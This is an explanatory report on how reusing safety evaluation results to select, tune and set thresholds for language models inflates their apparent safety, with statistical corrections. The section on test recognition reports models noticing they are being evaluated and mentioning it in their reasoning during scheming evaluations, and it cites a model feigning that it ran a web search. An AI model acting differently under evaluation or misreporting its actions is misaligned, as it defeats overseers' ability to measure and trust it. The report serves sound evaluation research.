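# Reusing safety evaluation results to select models, tune them and set thresholds

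## Safety scores and the ways they are used again

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model behaves unsafely, using a fixed set of prompts or scenarios and a fixed rule for scoring the model's responses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run safety evaluations before a release and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. By then the developer may already have used the same results to pick the model, direct its later training or decide what counts as acceptable. Reuse means using an evaluation's results to make a choice and then using them again as evidence about the thing chosen. It can make a model look safer than it is, though how much safer depends a good deal on the kind of reuse.

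A safety evaluation might consist of 500 harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware. A grader, often another language model, marks each reply as a refusal or compliance. If the tested model complies with 10 of the 500 requests, its reported score is 2%, and lower is better.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are published evaluations that different groups can run in the same form. Of these, 166 (79%) rely mainly or solely on the proportion of binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. The result is usually a single figure with no confidence interval. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, so most would count a mildly rude reply and a usable weapon recipe as one failure each. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating their counts as indicative.

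### What 500 prompts can establish

Nobody is much interested in these particular 500 requests. They matter as a sample of the harmful requests that someone could have written, and another sample of 500 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average over that population. For a yes/no score the standard error, which measures how far the reported score typically falls from that average, is

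SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the reported score and n the number of prompts. With p = 0.02 and n = 500 the standard error is 0.63 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%. Halving its width would take four times as many prompts.

The formula fails when the model gets a perfect score. If it refuses all 500 requests, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width, as if the evaluation had proved the model perfectly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is unreliable in other cases too. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,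 a standard alternative that works better near 0% and 100%. For 10 failures in 500, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%.

A model that refuses all 500 harmful prompts in a test could still comply with one such request in 170. If it complies with a share p of all such requests, the chance of 500 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^500. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.6%, and any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the upper bound for n prompts with no failures is roughly 3/n. Drug regulators know this as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes it as the required way to bound the risk of a side effect that no trial participant suffered.

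Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but often they are not. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Safety prompts can cluster in the same way. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 50 requests in ten wordings each, and a model that refuses one wording of a request refuses all ten. The effective sample is then 50, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.6% to about 6%.

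Language models generate text with some randomness, so a single reply may not show whether a model responds safely to even one prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with three replies per prompt, in which 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure and a small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures. Some of the pairs without failures probably passed by chance, because a model that gives a harmful reply to a prompt one time in ten will still produce three safe replies 73% of the time.

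### Three failure rates

The reported score is the rate observed on one run, while the true failure rate is what the model would show over unlimited fresh cases from the same source. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for chance in which questions went into the benchmark. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

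The third rate is the deployment failure rate, the rate in real use. This is the one a release decision needs, since it is real users and third parties who would bear the harm. It can differ greatly from the true failure rate, because real requests do not arrive in the proportions that an evaluation's designers chose. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They multiply its failure rate in each category of harm by the share of real conversations that fall into the category. The model complied with 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 15.2% of sexual-content prompts, a sevenfold difference. But sexual content is over a hundred times as common in real conversations, so the implied exposures are about 1 in 90,000 queries and 9 in 1,000, a difference of some 800 times. (These products come from the paper's inputs; the figure it prints for sexual content is lower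 and does not follow from its own formula.)

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. After a perfect run on 500 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. At that rate, a model would be expected to give 6,000 harmful replies to one million harmful requests.

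In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well evaluations predict the deployment failure rate by comparing forecasts with de-identified ChatGPT traffic. One baseline, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, it gave the right direction of change in 54% of cases, little better than chance. Their own method, which takes an ordinary sample of recent conversations and has the new model write the next reply, was right in 92% of cases on the same comparison. It still made large errors. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and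 later observed 35.2. These results come from one company's models, and the comparison with Challenging Prompts covers only disallowed content. Still, they suggest that an evaluation built from hard cases can be useful for finding failures but a poor guide to how often they will occur.

The gap between the true failure rate and the deployment failure rate exists even if a developer runs an evaluation only once. Reuse mainly widens the gap between the reported score and the true failure rate, which would otherwise be due to chance alone.

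### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning researchers have long split their data three ways to keep that gap small. They use training data to set the model's internal parameters, and validation data to compare versions and settle choices such as how long to train. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate the resulting model's performance. They keep the sets separate because a choice made by looking at some data tends to favour whatever does well on those data, including by luck. That luck does not carry over to new cases, so only data that played no part in the choice give an unbiased estimate.

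Failing to keep training and test data apart is a common cause of leakage, in which an artefact of how researchers gathered or processed the data inflates a model's apparent performance. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. They also re-examined papers on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed to beat older statistical methods by a wide margin. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

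Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with prediction competitions, where an outside party holds the test data and no entrant sees them until the contest ends. NIST has begun to offer something similar for AI models, through a programme announced in July 2026 that uses datasets developers cannot access (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A developer that runs a safety evaluation on its own servers, like the scientist, usually has all the test data from the start. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, observe that developers may run benchmarks regularly during development because they are a cheap source of frequent feedback. A safety evaluation used this way serves as validation data.

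### One result through a development cycle

Suppose a developer has four candidates for release, A to D, saved at different points in the same training run. They comply with 14, 10, 17 and 9 of the 500 harmful requests. The developer picks D, which has a reported score of 1.8%. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so D's lead of one request over B is nearly worthless as evidence that D is safer. D's score is also now subject to selection bias, the expected gap between a candidate's reported score and its true failure rate that results from choosing by score.

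Engineers then read D's nine failures and find that six involve a harmful request placed inside a fictional story. They write a small set of training examples of that kind, fine-tune D on them (train it a little further) and run the 500 requests again, which now produce three failures. This is adaptive reuse, in which earlier results shape later models that the developer measures on the same evaluation. D may have learned to recognize harmful requests in fictional stories generally, or only in stories like those in these 500 prompts. The new score of 0.6% is consistent with both explanations.

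Someone now has to decide whether three failures in 500 are few enough. If nobody wrote down a pass mark beforehand, a limit of 1% may well seem sensible, partly because the model meets it. The team may also have a classifier that screens replies before users see them, and may adjust its cut-off for flagging replies until it catches the three remaining failures. The team can then report zero failures in 500 in the system card.

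The 500 prompts influenced the system at every stage, so a reader of the card cannot use the rule of three to conclude that the true failure rate is below 0.6%. The rule applies only when the prompts had no influence on the system they test.

No step in this example is misconduct. Bowyer and colleagues assume that evaluations inform decisions about model selection and deployment, and Miller opens with an example of choosing between two models based on their scores. Eriksson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks when classifying the most capable general-purpose models. A developer who found nine harmful replies and did nothing would be behaving far worse. The problem arises when the developer presents the final score as if it came from a held-out evaluation, one whose cases and results have not influenced any choice about the model.

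### Leaked test items and models that recognise tests

Two other problems produce misleadingly good scores and are often confused with reuse. One is the leakage of test items into training data. If the 500 requests are on the public internet, a model may have trained on them, perhaps along with the approved refusals, and can then score well by recall. Reuse can inflate scores without this kind of leakage. In the example above, no test prompt entered the training data, but the test results still shaped the model through the developer's decisions. The boundary depends on definitions. Kapoor and Narayanan also count choosing a model's input variables by their performance on the test data as leakage, whereas this report calls it reuse.

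A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate instances of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. These instances labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. They seemed to rely largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Being able to tell the difference when asked does not show that a model acts on it. But in alignment evaluations, which probe for behaviour such as scheming, the model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in up to 26.8% of samples, against 0.018% in real traffic.

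Leakage, reuse and test recognition need different remedies. Removing the test items from the training data fixes leakage but not reuse. Writing 500 new requests from the same source would reveal both problems, because the score would get worse. It would not reveal test recognition, because a model that recognises the old prompts as a test will probably recognise the new ones too and look equally safe on both. The model's true failure rate would then differ from its failure rate in deployment.

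### Why safety evaluations are especially exposed

Reuse can distort any evaluation, but several features of safety evaluations make the distortion more likely and harder to notice. The most basic is that failures are rare, so a few prompts determine the score. Candidate D's 1.8% failure rate came from nine requests, and a developer who changes the model's responses to those nine gets a perfect score. A perfect score also doesn't distinguish well between models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% will get through 500 independent prompts without a failure 37% of the time, and one with half that rate will do so 61% of the time.

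Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common datasets for jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, typically hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Researchers often use even fewer, down to as few as 40, to save computing time or focus on harder examples. After 40 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 7%.

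Wanting a good result can also bias a team's safety scores. A team has much more reason to investigate, fix something and rerun the evaluation after an unexpected failure than after a clean result. If work tends to stop at the first clean result, the final score will tend to make the model look safer than it is, even if nobody intends this.

Finally, a developer may reuse an evaluation because there are few alternatives. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for well-understood risks with triggers fixed in advance, and another 33 search for new instances of anticipated risks. Only seven cover anything else. About 89% of the benchmarks use a fixed set of data, so rerunning one repeats the same prompts. For bias or jailbreaks, a developer who has overused one evaluation can probably find another. For a less familiar risk there may be only one, and the developer will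 need it both to improve the model and to judge the result.

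## Picking the best-scoring model

The simplest form of reuse is to run several finished models through one safety evaluation and release the one with the lowest measured failure rate. On average, that rate is lower than the model's true failure rate, because a model can come out lowest partly by luck. This happens even though none of the candidates has trained on the test prompts and each measured rate, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate.

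### Twenty equally safe candidates

Suppose that k candidates all have the same true failure rate p, so that only luck separates them, and that the developer tests each one on its own sample of n prompts. Each reported score equals p plus a random error, which is roughly normal with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, SE. The lowest score belongs to whichever candidate drew the most favourable error. Write m(k) for the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. By symmetry the smallest draw averages −m(k), so

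expected lowest score = p − SE × m(k)

The multiplier m(k) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, according to a table in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). For 20 candidates it is 1.87. It grows slowly, so the first few extra candidates cause most of the overestimate.

If 20 candidates each have a true failure rate of 3% and are each tested on 500 prompts, the standard error of each score is 0.76 percentage points. The best score will fall 1.87 × 0.76 = 1.42 points below the true rate on average, at about 1.6%. (An exact binomial calculation gives 1.7%, because the distribution of failure counts is skewed this close to zero.) The winner's true failure rate is still 3%, so a developer who published its score would be reporting about half the real rate, solely because they picked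 the best of 20 scores.

Real candidates are seldom independent. Checkpoints from one training run behave alike, and the developer usually gives them all the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, all 20 scores fall together. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the part that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of only SE × √(1 − ρ), and choosing can exploit only that part:

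expected lowest score = p − SE × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

With ρ = 0.8, the shortfall drops to 0.64 points and the expected best score is about 2.4%. The bias is smaller, but the score is not much more precise, because the shared luck has a standard deviation of 0.68 points and moves the winner's score as much as any other model's.

The bias does not depend on the candidates having equal true rates. Smith and Winkler named the general result the optimizer's curse, and Ben-Haim's notes contain a short proof, which I apply here to failure rates. The chosen candidate's score is no higher than the truly safest candidate's score, since the developer took the lowest. Its true rate is no lower than the safest candidate's, by definition. So its score minus its true rate cannot exceed the same difference for the safest candidate, which averages zero if scores are unbiased. On average, then, the chosen candidate's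 score is no higher than its true rate. The proof requires only unbiased scores, which need not be normally distributed or independent.

The size of the bias depends on how far apart the candidates' true values are. With three candidates whose true values are equal, the expected error is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring candidates are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart, where the best candidate scores highest 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction*, which fixed a simulation mistake that had made the bias appear to fade much faster.

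### How much of the winner's lead is real

Candidates do usually differ, which is why developers compare them. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true failure rates among the candidates. If the true rates and the errors are both roughly normal, and the errors are independent, the best estimate of any candidate's true rate is

average + B × (score − average), where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the group average. B is the share of a candidate's lead that is real. The table applies the formula to the 20 candidates, whose average rate is 3%, and uses a standard error of 0.76 points for all of them (it would be somewhat smaller for the safer candidates).

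| Spread of true rates (τ) | Expected best score | Winner's expected true rate | Real share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 3.0% | none |
| 0.38 points | 1.4% | 2.7% | one fifth |
| 0.76 points | 1.0% | 2.0% | one half |

In the bottom row, choosing by score was well worth doing, because it cut the failure rate from 3% to 2% with no further training. But the winner's score overstates the improvement, putting the failure rate at 1%.

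A developer can estimate τ by checking how much more the scores vary than chance would predict. Candidates A to D had 14, 10, 17 and 9 failures in 500. The variance of these counts is 13.7, while independent errors alone would produce about 12.2. The factor B is therefore only 0.11, and D's estimated failure rate is 2.4%, compared with its reported 1.8% and the group's 2.5%. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, however, chance explains only a fifth as much variation between them, so the factor B rises to 0.82 and D's estimate falls to 1.9%. Four candidates are too few to estimate τ with any confidence. A developer should still keep the results for each prompt, because the estimates depend heavily on how the errors correlate and the totals alone do not reveal this.

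Shrinkage can change the ranking when candidates have different standard errors, but not when they all have the same one. Suppose one candidate fails 1 of 100 prompts and another fails 30 of 2,000. The first has the lower raw failure rate, 1.0% against 1.5%. With an average of 3% and τ at 0.76 points, the shrunken estimates are 2.7% and 1.8%, so the second is the better choice. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by shrunken estimates from the start.

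Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the distribution of true values. For a pool of similar checkpoints, it can be roughly estimated from the spread of the scores. The objection is stronger when the pool mixes models with very different safety training, because there is little reason to pull all their scores towards one average. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of shrinkage reduced bias better than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

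### Measured effects on language models

The best measurements of the bias come from capability benchmarks, where a high score is good and the bias is therefore upward. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the top entries on 14 leaderboards. They resampled the tasks, ranked the models again each time, and recorded how far the winner's score on each resample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. The estimates range from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 on a LiveBench test of instruction following with 81 models and only 50 tasks.

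On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score overstates the leaders' true performance by 0.9 points. That is about half a standard error, compared with the 1.87 standard errors expected when picking the best of 20 equally good and independent candidates. The overstatement is smaller here because most of the 173 models had no realistic chance of coming first, and the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score in 2025.

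Xu and colleagues also tested their correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picking the top-scoring model on one half and scoring it on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the two scores differed by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Because the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, it should be about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the whole.

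Choosing a prompt by its score inflates that score, just as choosing a model does. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Scoring the winning prompt on the data used to choose it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

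Some of that gap must be the winning prompt's real advantage over the average prompt rather than luck, because the reference spreads its weight over the whole shortlist of prompts. With the paper's settings, a prompt that scores five points higher gets only 5% more weight. For a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly chose a prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Winning prompts chosen and scored on the same data came out 0.7 to 0.9 points above those estimates, and this difference is probably closer to the part due to luck.

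This work includes no comparable audit of safety leaderboards. The absolute bias could well be smaller for safety scores, because the standard error shrinks as failures become rare, but the relative bias could be much larger. An error of 0.9 points is about 1% of a score of 79% but nearly half of a failure rate of 2%.

### Safest, 1.6%, or good enough to release

A developer may use the winning score to argue that the winner is safer than the other candidates, that its failure rate is 1.6%, or that its rate is below the pass mark. The same score can support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

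Whether the winner is safer than its rivals depends on the differences between their scores, and luck that affects all the scores equally doesn't change those differences. If the developer must release a model and has no other information, even a tiny lead makes the winner the best bet, but it may be only slightly more likely than its rivals to be the safest. When Xu and colleagues resampled SWE-bench Verified, the two joint leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed model came first 26% of the time. They group 13 models into a leading tier whose order the benchmark cannot determine.

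Selection bias fully affects the claim that the failure rate is 1.6%, so the claim can be badly wrong even if the developer picked the right model.

Whether the winner passes depends on how far its score is below the limit. If the limit is 5%, a winner that scores 1.6% probably passes even after adding 1.4 percentage points to correct for bias. If the limit is 2%, the same score is weak evidence of passing, since 20 independent candidates with true rates of 3% will produce at least one score of 2% or lower about nine times in ten. In that case, the developer would be right to prefer the winner but would not have enough evidence to say that it had passed.

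### Corrections and their costs

The cleanest correction is to run the winner on fresh prompts from the same source. In the 20-candidate example, the new score will average 3%, regardless of how correlated the candidates are or how the developer chose among them. This requires another 500 prompts, and the developer has to resist using them to choose again. If a poor fresh score leads the developer to switch to the runner-up, the fresh prompts have also been used for selection. A developer with no new prompts can choose on 250 of the old ones and measure on the other 250, but this raises both standard errors by 41%, which makes both the choice and the measurement worse.

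Simultaneous confidence bounds account for selection without requiring new data, but they are wider than ordinary bounds. An ordinary 95% upper bound for a candidate with 8 failures in 500 is 2.9%, which in the example excludes the true rate of 3%. The Bonferroni method instead gives each of the 20 candidates a 99.75% bound, so the chance that any bound fails is at most 5%, whichever candidate is selected. The selected candidate's upper bound becomes 3.9%, which includes the true rate. The drawback is that the correction is the same whether the best candidate is far ahead of the others or tied with them.

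Conditional inference takes account of the gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the method, which Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey published as *Inference on Winners* in 2024. The developer is studying this model only because its score beat the runner-up's, so the analysis should use the distribution of the score given that it won. This is a normal distribution with one end cut off. The developer can use it to compute an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and intervals that remain valid for the chosen model.

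The width of the conditional interval depends on how close the runner-up's score is. Suppose the winner scores 1.6%, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.76 points. If the runner-up scored 3.0%, the conditional 95% upper bound is just over 3.1%, which is lower than the simultaneous bound. If the runner-up scored 1.8%, the bound rises to about 10%. The normal approximation is crude that far out, but the large increase is real. A score that only just won could easily have come from a much worse model by chance, and the method cannot rule that out. As the gap between the two scores closes, the interval can become infinitely long.

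*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reduces the method to a simple rule. The evaluator computes a p-value for each candidate, testing the hypothesis that its failure rate is at or above the pass mark. At the 5% level, the winner passes only if its p-value is less than 5% of the runner-up's. The rule can beat a simultaneous test only if some rivals have failure rates clearly above the pass mark.

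Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also proposed a hybrid, which combines the conditional interval with a simultaneous one to stop it from growing without limit. However, *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid's guarantee holds only on average over all the candidates that might have won, and no longer for the one that did. The user must also decide how to divide the permitted error between the two parts, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that this division keeps the interval too wide even when the winner stands out. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead add some randomness to the choice itself in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. That leaves more information for estimating the winner's performance, but the top scorer will sometimes lose, which may be hard to defend to anyone outside the statistics team when the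 decision concerns safety.

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection on different parts of the data. The developer divides the 500 prompts into five groups, picks the best candidate on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and rotates until each group has served once as the test. In the 20-candidate example, the five scores average 3%, which is the correct figure. For finished models this takes little computation, because the developer only has to re-sort stored results. If the selection involves training, every rotation needs its own training runs, which is usually infeasible for a large language model.

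The resulting figure describes the procedure "choose the lowest scorer". It is not quite an estimate for the model about to ship, because different rotations may choose different candidates. Near-ties can also reduce the coverage of intervals. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with close candidates, coverage fell to 89.8% for intervals from repeated splits that always took the top scorer, while intervals based on a smoother weighting kept between 93.7% and 96.0%.

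All of these methods correct the estimate after a noisy choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010) show in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance in the score used for choosing is at least as important as lack of bias, because a search can pick a model whose score is high by chance. Using more prompts per candidate reduces this variance, which improves the choice and makes the correction smaller.

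### Selection that nobody reports

Most of these corrections require information about the models that the selected one was compared with. A reader who sees only the figure 1.6% in a system card will assume that there was one candidate and one run.

A developer can also pick the best score from several runs of one model. Running it with five random seeds and four system prompts, for example, gives 20 scores to choose from. If replies are sampled randomly, picking the best seed improves nothing, because users will get newly sampled replies. But picking the best system prompt can improve the model's behavior if the developer deploys the model with that prompt. In both cases, rerunning the test with new test prompts and newly sampled replies would show how much of the best score was luck.

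A choice between judges is harder to detect. A developer might try three grading models and report the results from the one that finds the fewest failures. If that judge is more lenient than the others, testing on new prompts won't correct the low score, because the same judge will grade the new responses too leniently as well. A developer can also leave out benchmarks, so that each published score may be accurate but the set as a whole makes the model look better than it is. Xu and colleagues exclude these problems from their correction, which takes the released responses and judgements as given. They say that regenerated replies and rerun judges need a separate assessment.

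The best-documented case of unreported selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the best. They identified 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

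To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them, although the confidence intervals overlap. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

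LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain. Their paper gives it as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replies that the simulation merely draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants, which a leaderboard ought to reveal, with noise from a limited number of votes.

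That distinction is right, and it is the one used in shrinkage. If the variants truly differ, part of the gain from testing 27 of them comes from picking a better model. But the distinction does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because a reader who does not know how many variants were tested cannot work out how much of the score to believe. LMArena has since said that it will mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in after release, if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel.

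That remedy works for Chatbot Arena because its users keep voting, and each new vote dilutes the ones that influenced the choice. A set of 500 safety prompts is fixed, so unless somebody writes new ones, the score the developer quotes for the winning model will still include the luck that helped it win.

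## Letting each result guide the next version

Teams more often revise a model repeatedly than pick the best of, say, 20 finished ones. They test a version, change something in response to the result and run the same prompts again, so each new version depends on how earlier versions happened to do on those prompts. The corrections for picking a winner do not cover this, because they assume that the scores did not affect which models were candidates.

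### How quickly the error can grow

Suppose first that the developer fixes a list of k models before seeing any results and tests them all on n cases, which come independently from one source. Blum and Hardt (2015) give the standard bound for this situation in *The Ladder*:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of error of √(ln(40k) / 2n). For 500 prompts, that is 6.1 percentage points for one model, 8.2 for 20 and 10.3 for 1,000. These margins are too wide to be useful for a model that fails 2% of the time, because the formula ignores how rare failures are. The formula still shows how slowly the error grows with the number of models. It grows as √(log k / n), so testing 1,000 models instead of one less than doubles it.

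If the developer uses each score to decide which model to build next, the error bound has to cover every model that might have been built, because luck on the test prompts influences which ones get built. A test with 500 prompts has 501 possible scores, so the first score could lead to up to 501 different second models. By the twentieth run there are 501^19 possible models, although the developer builds only 20. Using 501^19 in place of k in the formula raises the margin of error to 35 points. In general, the error can grow as √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

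*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which began the formal study of this problem, compares how many cases are needed for a given accuracy. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but in direct proportion to the number of questions if later ones depend on exact answers to earlier ones. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives √(k/n) as the exact order of the worst-case bias for yes/no prediction problems, where k is the number of questions and n the number of cases, so no proof could establish a bound of lower order.

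Both rates assume that cases are drawn independently from a single source and that scores lie between 0 and 1. The adaptive rate applies however the developer uses the scores, even to cheat, so an ordinary developer may do far better.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt show how to reach the worst case in a prediction competition of the kind hosted by Kaggle. Participants submit yes/no answers for a set of cases, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. The attack has three steps:

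1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The participant kept each list because it was right slightly more than half the time on the leaderboard's cases. With 4,000 cases, the kept lists average about 50.6% correct. Because the lists are independent of each other, a majority vote adds up their small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the participant has kept about 500 lists, and a majority vote of those lists should get about 61% of the cases right. Picking the best of the 1,000 lists would give only about 52.6%.

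The combined list contains no information about cases outside the leaderboard, so it gets about half of those right, like any other random list. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score moved well away from 50%, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to block the attack. The rounding would have to be as coarse as about 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels, or 1.6 percentage points here.

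A team might well try 20 small changes to a system prompt, keep each one that lowers the failure rate on its 500 test prompts, and ship all the kept changes together. If none of the changes has any real effect, this is much like guessing at random and keeping the guesses that score well. Each kept change lowered the failure rate on those prompts by luck, and some of these chance reductions may add up.

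### The reusable holdout

In a second paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a way to reuse test data many times without fitting to them. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can examine freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can see. For a safety evaluation, these could be an open set of prompts, which engineers read and train on, and a closed set. Each time the team submits a new version, the algorithm works as follows:

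1. It computes the failure rate on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the two rates with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the rate on the open set. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the rate on the closed set with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
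5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise gives the algorithm a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Replacing any one case in the closed set would barely change the probability of any answer, so the team learns almost nothing about individual cases and cannot tailor a version to them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that users do not need to understand this, because the method looks the same from outside as an ordinary holdout set.

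Only versions whose scores on the open and closed sets differ widely count against the budget. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of cases, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of the number of cases.

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with 10,000 random attributes per case and labels assigned by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. It kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%. The analyst had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes, so testing on it could no longer reveal the overfitting. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap,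 which resamples the same data, would have solved this.

With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did carry a weak signal, and the analyst still found a useful classifier.

Those four points are a serious obstacle for safety, because an algorithm that ignores smaller differences cannot tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 5%. The proven guarantee is even harder to obtain. A team that wants to test 20 versions with an error of at most one point, 95% confidence and a budget of one would need about 110 million cases to satisfy the theorem. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones.

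The earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues describes another method, which adds noise to every answer. With n cases, it can answer a number of adaptive questions roughly proportional to n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can answer many more than that in general. The same paper describes a method in which the number of cases needed depends mainly on the number of rounds of feedback, so testing ten versions at once takes far fewer cases than testing them one after another. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) proposes charging for each question and spending the money on new cases.

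### Showing less of the score

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, limits how often a participant learns anything new. If a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A participant who submits random lists and tries to combine the slightly better ones will usually see no change in the score, and so can't tell which lists were better.

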